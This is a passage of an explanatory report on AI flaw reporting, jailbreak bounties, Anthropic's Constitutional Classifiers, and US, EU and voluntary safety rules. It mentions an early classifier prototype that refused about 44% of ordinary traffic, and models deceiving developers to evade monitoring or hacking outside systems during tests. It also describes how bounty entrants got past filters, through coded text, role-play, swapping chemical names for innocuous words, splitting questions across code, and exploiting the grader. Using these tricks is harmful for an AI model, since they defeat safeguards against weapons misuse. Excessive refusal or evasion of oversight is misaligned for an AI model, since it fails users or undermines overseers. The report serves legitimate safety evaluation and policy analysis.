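FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both by asking different questions depending on the flaw. The finder goes through eight steps, from classifying the problem to producing a report and choosing where to send it. The first answers determine which later questions appear, so someone reporting offensive output doesn't have to fill in fields meant for a stolen password. Only six of the 17 to 30 fields are compulsory.

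The form also gives guidance on sexual images of children, which only one of the 12 existing systems did. Saving or forwarding such an image as evidence may be a crime, even if the finder's purpose is to report it, so the usual advice to attach proof would be dangerous in these cases.

FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that people and software can read. The finder can download it without leaving a copy on the system, or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues developed the form with help from organisations that would receive the reports, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and the CERT centre.

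The separate forms that FLARE-AI is meant to connect are already in use. FLARE-AI is open source and has an early demonstration online. The recipients shown in its design had committed to taking part when the paper was written, but agreeing to receive reports doesn't oblige a company to fix anything or reply by a deadline. An industry-wide safe harbour is still a proposal. FLARE-AI could do some of the work of the proposed coordination centre by delivering reports, but developers would still have to agree on when to publish a flaw their systems share.

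## Paying outsiders to break safeguards

Few companies accept jailbreaks under their reporting rules, but Anthropic and OpenAI run separate bounties for the most dangerous ones. They mainly want universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, because someone trying to make a weapon needs many good answers. Suppose the work has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a similar model in *Constitutional Classifiers* to argue that blocking universal jailbreaks greatly reduces the help a novice can get. The model is only illustrative, since an attacker can ask again or look elsewhere for a missing step.

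### How a jailbreak bounty differs from a bug bounty

A tester who can open another customer's order has clearly found a software flaw, but a model's answer about a dangerous chemical may be vague, incomplete or wrong. The organiser of a jailbreak bounty therefore has to decide how good an answer must be to count. Anthropic collects answers to each test question from a model without safeguards, and a language model lists the main facts in them. A grading model then checks the answers that entrants obtain against this list. In Anthropic's first trial, an answer counted if it scored at least half the average for answers from the model without safeguards.

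The organiser also has to choose who may enter, because a winner will have a working method for getting dangerous answers. Anthropic chose participants for its first trial based on their experience, available time and "demonstrated ethical judgment". OpenAI looks for experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

Deciding what to pay for repeat findings is harder for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic's bounty for software flaws pays only the first person to report one, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. A jailbreak can have endless variants, and an old one may work on a new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked on Claude Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8. A bounty that pays only for new jailbreaks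 gives entrants little reason to check old ones, but one that pays for every repeat lets them earn money by changing a few words.

### Anthropic's first trial

Anthropic used its bounties to develop Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters based on a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects that Anthropic calls a constitution. For example, a model may explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to obtain restricted ones. A language model writes many sample requests and answers on both kinds of subject, and other programs then translate them, reword them and rewrite them as jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two filters on these examples. One checks users' requests, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and cuts it off if necessary. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

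The first trial ran for two months on HackerOne, a bounty platform. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. They had to find a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent at least 3,000 hours, and probably about 4,700.

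None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes. Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grader than by getting past the filters, for instance with very long answers that happened to contain enough of the listed facts. One report seemed to contain answers to every question, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter triggered. Anthropic didn't count this against the filters, though the fault would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

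The prototype was also too strict to sell, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it reduced their success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

### The public challenge of February 2025

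Anthropic then let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safeguards from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge was to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh.

One of the four used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline, and two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. They shared $55,000. Successful tricks included writing in code, role-play, and replacing the name of a chemical with a harmless word.

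Faster feedback may help explain why this challenge had winners and the earlier trial had none. The public entrants could have an answer graded immediately and adjust their attack, whereas most invited entrants got feedback once and could then resubmit once. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could judge an answer only by trying to follow it. More effort doesn't explain the difference, since the public entrants spent about 3,700 hours, probably less than the invited ones had. The questions were also different, and the filters may have been too. Anthropic didn't state which version the challenge used, but if it was the improved one, it was much less strict than the prototype.

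Luck may have played a part as well. One public entrant in 339 found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 people in the first trial had had the same chance, all of them would have failed about 58% of the time:

(1 − 1/339)^183 ≈ 0.58

The same calculation gives 11% when it includes all four people who answered every question. The two results are therefore weak evidence that the prototype was harder to break, although its high refusal rate makes that likely.

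### The redesigned filters

Further attacks showed Anthropic why separate filters for requests and answers were weak. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through some computer code and ask the model to put them together. The model could also refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", which a filter checking only the answer would not flag. Two such disguises reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. A novice who gets a detailed answer this way may not notice that it is wrong.

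*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic fixed this in three steps. First, it replaced the filter on requests with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the old pair of filters. Second, Anthropic had a small filter check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger filter.

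In the final design, a probe does the first check. The probe is a simple formula applied to activations the model already calculates, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the larger filter at 45%.

Paid testers attacked each design. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

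| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final design with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design needs much less extra computing than the old one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra at about 1% when the design guards Claude Opus 4. The same announcement reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and the fall from that rate is about a third.

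The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final design over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk attack. At the old design's rate, they would have found about 3.7, but if attempts are independent, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testers, questions and guarded models also changed between trials, so the result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the final design is stronger.

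### Anthropic's private programmes

Anthropic has raised its top reward as its filters have improved. The original programme paid up to $15,000. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (May 2025) offered $25,000 for breaking filters the company hadn't yet released. Anthropic's permanent *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Accepted entrants get free access to a copy of the company's latest, most advanced model with its current filters.

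Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking it under a bounty and found no universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. Within days of the launch, the US government imposed export rules on the model because of an alleged jailbreak reported by Amazon, and Anthropic suspended access. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic argued that the technique was simple, worked on other models and revealed no flaw in Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was out of proportion to it.

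After restoring access, Anthropic proposed a scale for measuring how serious a hacking jailbreak is. It scores four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 whatever the other scores. For example, a jailbreak that helped a model find a famous software flaw before anyone knew about it would have rated highly then, but would rate 0 now that every scanner detects the flaw. The scale would help Anthropic and a government discuss a case like Amazon's, although they could still disagree about what existing tools can do. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of such jailbreaks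 in Fable 5.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required entrants to find one prompt that, in a new chat, would get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), had only five questions and covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward.

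| Round | Model | Questions | Prize for a universal jailbreak | Other prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 for answering all ten with several prompts |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | The same |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| From July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not announced | $50,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

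Requiring one prompt to work on all questions targets the most dangerous kind of jailbreak, which a novice can copy and reuse without understanding it. But a real attacker can use a different trick for each question and spend many turns on each. A model could therefore withstand the official challenge and still answer every question for a patient expert. The 2025 rounds partly addressed this with a $10,000 prize for using several prompts, but the 2026 rounds had no fixed prize for doing so.

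OpenAI's announcements don't report whether anyone has won, so the higher reward isn't evidence that the earlier prizes went unclaimed.

### What the public programmes accept

OpenAI (2026) launched its public safety bounty on 25 March. It covers attacks in which hidden instructions make someone else's AI agent leak data or do something harmful. It also accepts reports of agents misusing OpenAI's website on a large scale, leaks of confidential information about how its models reason, and ways around account bans or controls on automated use. OpenAI refers people who find jailbreaks to its private campaigns instead.

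An attack with hidden instructions must work at least half the time to qualify. This makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some serious attacks. An attack that works 10% of the time would still hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read the instructions.

Under rules dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic's public security bounty covers weaknesses in the company's infrastructure and code. Reports must include a working demonstration, and Anthropic may reject theoretical ones written by AI. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, but people can report them to a separate email address.

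OpenAI's older security bounty paid for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. OpenAI raised the bounty's rewards in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports basic rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. The $50,000 reward for a universal biology jailbreak is therefore more than the basic reward for most critical software flaws, but less than a third of the $172,000 maximum.

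### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed prize shows only that the people who tried didn't succeed in the time they had. By the rule of three, no winners among 183 entrants is consistent with up to about 1.6% of similar people being able to win, or about 160 out of 10,000 equally skilled attackers.

Time matters too. If Anthropic had closed its public challenge after five days, it would have had no winners to report.

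The entrants may also not be the strongest attackers. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An unclaimed prize therefore doesn't mean a safeguard is unbreakable. OpenAI's invited entrants may include people as skilled as those experts, but the company hasn't published how many took part or how long they spent.

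The reward has to be large enough to attract such people. Anthropic's first trial paid about $20 per hour of effort, and the public challenge paid about $15. Specialists can earn far more elsewhere, so many entrants must have taken part out of curiosity, for the reputation or in hope of a much larger prize. Even a contest with a larger prize fund, such as the $300,000 one Kahn reported on, divides the money among many people.

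An unclaimed prize is therefore most informative when it is large, stays open for months and attracts many experts who get detailed feedback.

### The prize and the attacker's reward

Anthropic expects criminals who could make money from cyberattacks to try to get around Fable 5's safeguards. A bounty pays once for a jailbreak, but a criminal group could use it against many victims. A group that expected to extort $1 million could spend several times OpenAI's $50,000 on specialists and still make a profit. Terrorists who want a biological weapon may not care about money, so no prize can match what the jailbreak is worth to them.

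The prize can be useful even if it is smaller than an attacker's gain. Most people who are good at breaking models don't want to help criminals, and they can win a bounty without risking prison. Attackers also work under worse conditions, because they have no grader to tell them which answers are right, and the developer may close their accounts or change its filters while they are still experimenting. Raising the prize makes sense mainly because it persuades honest experts to spend more time on the test, which makes it more informative.

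### Secrecy and invitation-only entry

Everyone who enters OpenAI's biology bounty must sign a confidentiality agreement. In the 2025 rounds and the April 2026 round, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Entrants to Anthropic's private programme may disclose that it exists and that they took part, but they need permission to publish a jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. Anthropic may publish the data they submit.

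These terms let the developer control what the public learns about the results. It can announce that thousands of hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak, while an entrant who thinks the grading was unfair can't publish the evidence. Entrants also give up the credit that comes with publication, which makes the prize less attractive to the most skilled attackers, whose failure would be stronger evidence that the safeguards work.

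Developers want jailbreaks kept confidential because a published one can spread dangerous methods. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this concern by including a score for how easily attackers can find a technique. A public technique gets the highest score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The argument for confidentiality is strong for biological weapons but much weaker for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic's public security bounty supports researchers' right to publish those flaws once they have agreed on the timing with the company.

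For some trials, Anthropic has published the number of entrants, hours, payments and successful attacks, including failures of its own filters, without revealing prompts that would still work. OpenAI could do the same for its biology bounty.

Invitation-only entry shares a drawback with Gray Swan's private contests: it keeps out capable strangers. Anthropic turned down about half the applicants for its first trial. In 2025 it said it was limiting entry so that it could give entrants timely feedback. The public challenge used an automated grader instead of limiting entry, but the grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and its instant feedback made the filters easier to break.

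## Legal duties and the companies' record

The companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues. Only some of that regulation is now in place. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to test and protect them. American states mostly require developers to publish how they do this and to follow what they publish. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements to new federal duties.

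### Which promises are now law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and largely follows California's law. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028.

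The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's figure. A code of practice details how developers can comply. Signing it is optional, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show another way that it complies.

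The table separates duties to do something from duties to publish or report on it.

| Promise of 2023 | Duty to do it | Duty to publish or report |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | EU: evaluate the model, including by attacking it | California: publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and a summary of the results with each new model |
| Weight security | EU: "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on | California: describe how the company protects unreleased weights |
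| Insider safeguards | EU code: background checks and other controls on people with access to unreleased weights | California: cover insiders as well as outsiders in that description |
| Outside reporting | EU code: a secure channel for reports and, where appropriate, bug bounties | California: publish a way to contact the company |

California requires a company to explain how it assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't require red teaming. The company must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it could comply by saying it used none. The EU code does require outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

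Signatories of the EU code must name the attackers their weight security is meant to withstand, including insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. Anthropic's main security standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", so the European Commission may have to decide how capable an insider the code covers. California's duty on weight security and the code's security measures stop applying once a developer publishes a model's weights, but the testing duties still apply.

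Outside reporting has the least legal support. None of the three state laws requires a bug bounty or a safe harbour for researchers. California has a state channel for the public to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if it fitted that last description. Under the EU code, a theft of weights is reportable even if nobody is hurt, and the first report is due within five days.

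### What a violation costs

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

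For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum penalty would be $1.5 billion. One violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue. The public embarrassment of a court case there would probably matter more than the penalty.

One important strength of the state laws is that a company can now break the law by breaking its own safety policy. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but leaves them largely free to decide what those frameworks say. A developer can make vague commitments, which are easier to keep than precise ones, and it can change an inconvenient framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

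Somebody also has to find out whether the company followed the framework. The attorney general can't see inside a company's servers, and employees who might report a violation have only the limited protection described earlier. Illinois's annual audits could help if the auditors get enough access to check the controls directly instead of reading the company's description of them.

### The federal tests of hacking ability

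President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary government tests of how well AI models can hack (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design the testing system. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies finished on time, according to a White House official, and were discussing the next steps in early August.

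The order describes the process as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified set of tests.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
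4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of services such as power and water.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes them as coming before public release. This timing could give defenders more time before the public gets the model. The 30 days are also a maximum, whereas the EU code's 20 business days for outside testing are a minimum.

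The order doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. A high score can make a model "covered", which can lead to early access for defenders, but the order sets no score that would block a release. It also states that this part does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Because the tests are classified, customers may never learn how a model scored.

The government can still stop a model by other means. The mandatory export restrictions that led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 came later in the same month as the order. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. A developer therefore can't be sure that a voluntary test won't lead to mandatory restrictions. This might discourage some companies from taking part, or persuade them to raise problems with officials before launch rather than after.

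### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to make the 2023 promises, did not sign.

Trump also signed an executive order that day. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The safety commitments are in the accord, which has four layers:

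- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

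The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The summer's testing accidents made this an obvious subject to include. The 2023 promises included testing for hacking ability, but nothing as direct about a company's own model attacking outsiders during a test.

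Under the accord, a company is expected to fix the problem after a bad result, supervised by its board. The accord doesn't specify which results should stop a release, and nobody outside the company can order a release stopped. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. They also note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

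The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House then announced these deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee |

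Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that nothing fixes when the auditors that companies hire must finish their work. A company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined a single control, and its board committee could review compliance in January without any outside findings. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* is firmer about the minimum standards, to which the signatories "committed", than about the board meeting, but the companies set those standards themselves.

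### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of the 2023 promises. It covers the 15 companies that signed that year and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The study divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the question described.

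OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The earlier group had only about two months more to prepare, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited those companies' businesses better.

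The scores for the four security promises were mostly low:

- **Testing:** only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teams had covered every risk on the White House list.
- **Weight security:** the average was 17%, the lowest for any commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three available points, and 11 companies got none.
- **Insider safeguards:** this was one of the three questions about weight security. Only Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider threat programme.
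- **Outside reporting:** the average was 34%, and half the companies got no points.

The paper's results section gives 22.9% for weight security instead of 17%. If the individual company scores are correct, 17% is the right figure, because three companies scored two points each and two scored one, for a total of eight out of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

These numbers measure disclosure more directly than security. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and it didn't cover how companies protect their weights. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company with no security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too much openness about security could weaken it. But for each of the three questions on weight security, at least one company publicly met the standard, so the others could presumably have disclosed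 something without helping thieves. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had an insider threat programme without revealing how to evade it.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the low score on outside reporting. A bug bounty can't attract reports if nobody knows about it, so a company that runs one has good reason to advertise it. If the researchers found no sign of a bounty, there probably wasn't one, or it was too hard to find to do much good.

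Some of the zeros may also reflect the commitments more than the companies. Several signatories, such as Scale AI and Palantir, don't mainly develop models and may have few valuable weights to protect. They scored zero on weight security, while companies that didn't make images or sound got full marks for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. Excluding companies without important models would raise the average score for weight security, although Meta and Nvidia would still have zeros.

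The scoring needed a fair amount of judgement too. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 76%. If each had awarded points at random 53% of the time, which is the average final score, they would have agreed on about half:

0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50

The real agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. All four authors discussed the other 117 answers until they agreed on a score for each. Differences of a few points between companies mean little, but the gap between 83% and 13% is far too large to come from such disagreements.

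### The Summer 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and covers safety practices more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in the three areas closest to the 2023 security promises.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Answered the survey |
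|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | No |

Risk assessment includes internal and external testing and bug bounties, and governance includes whistleblowing. None of the 37 indicators is specifically about weight security or insider threats, although both could affect a broader grade. A company could therefore improve its protection against theft considerably without its grade changing much.

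The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest overall scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering can also raise a company's score, because it gives the experts more to credit and because taking part is itself one of the indicators. On a scale up to 4.3, Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 are too close for the difference to mean anything, but the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is much harder to explain by secrecy alone.

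The Future of Life Institute also has its own views about what companies should do. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A reader who disagrees with that statement could reasonably ignore this part of the score. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts largely agreed or a few harsh graders pulled down the averages.

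The grades rely on evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they leave out OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, Anthropic's break-ins and everything the two companies did in response. They do reflect that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already weakened or withdrawn promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. The experts also found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

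### Should the rules be binding?

Companies can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes a burden, as the weakened pause commitments show. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. Pascal argued that the companies decide how much risk to take while the public bears the consequences. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, also doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the summer's hacking incidents.

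Some members of Congress agree. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department carry out compulsory reviews of advanced AI systems. Roll Call (2026) reported that Hawley supported the June order but wanted to "go farther". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, said voluntary reviews weren't enough for models like Claude Mythos.

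One objection to these laws is that they burden small firms. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2025 that start-ups couldn't afford to follow different rules in every state. The $500 million revenue threshold largely removes this problem under the present laws, since a company that large can afford to write a safety framework. The objection is stronger in Europe, where a small company that trains a powerful enough model faces the main duties whatever its revenue.

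Fixed rules can also become outdated quickly. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still uses a computing threshold, but it lets companies choose their testing methods and requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year. This flexibility keeps a law from requiring outdated tests, but makes it harder to say that a company has tested too little.

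In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. Large companies can spread the cost of an audit over more customers, and they often help to write the standards. But if a rule applies only to large companies, their smallest rivals don't bear its costs. Sacks's complaint is stronger against a licensing system, in which a newcomer would need permission before selling anything.

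Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a planned signing of the June order because he objected to an earlier version of its text, saying that the United States was ahead of China and should do nothing to endanger its lead. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, describes the vice president praising the same preference for working with companies over regulating them. How much a rule would slow American developers depends on what it requires. Publishing a framework takes a few people some weeks, but a compulsory review could delay every major launch. The China argument is harder to apply to rules on securing model weights, because a rule that slowed a company down could also stop China from getting its model.
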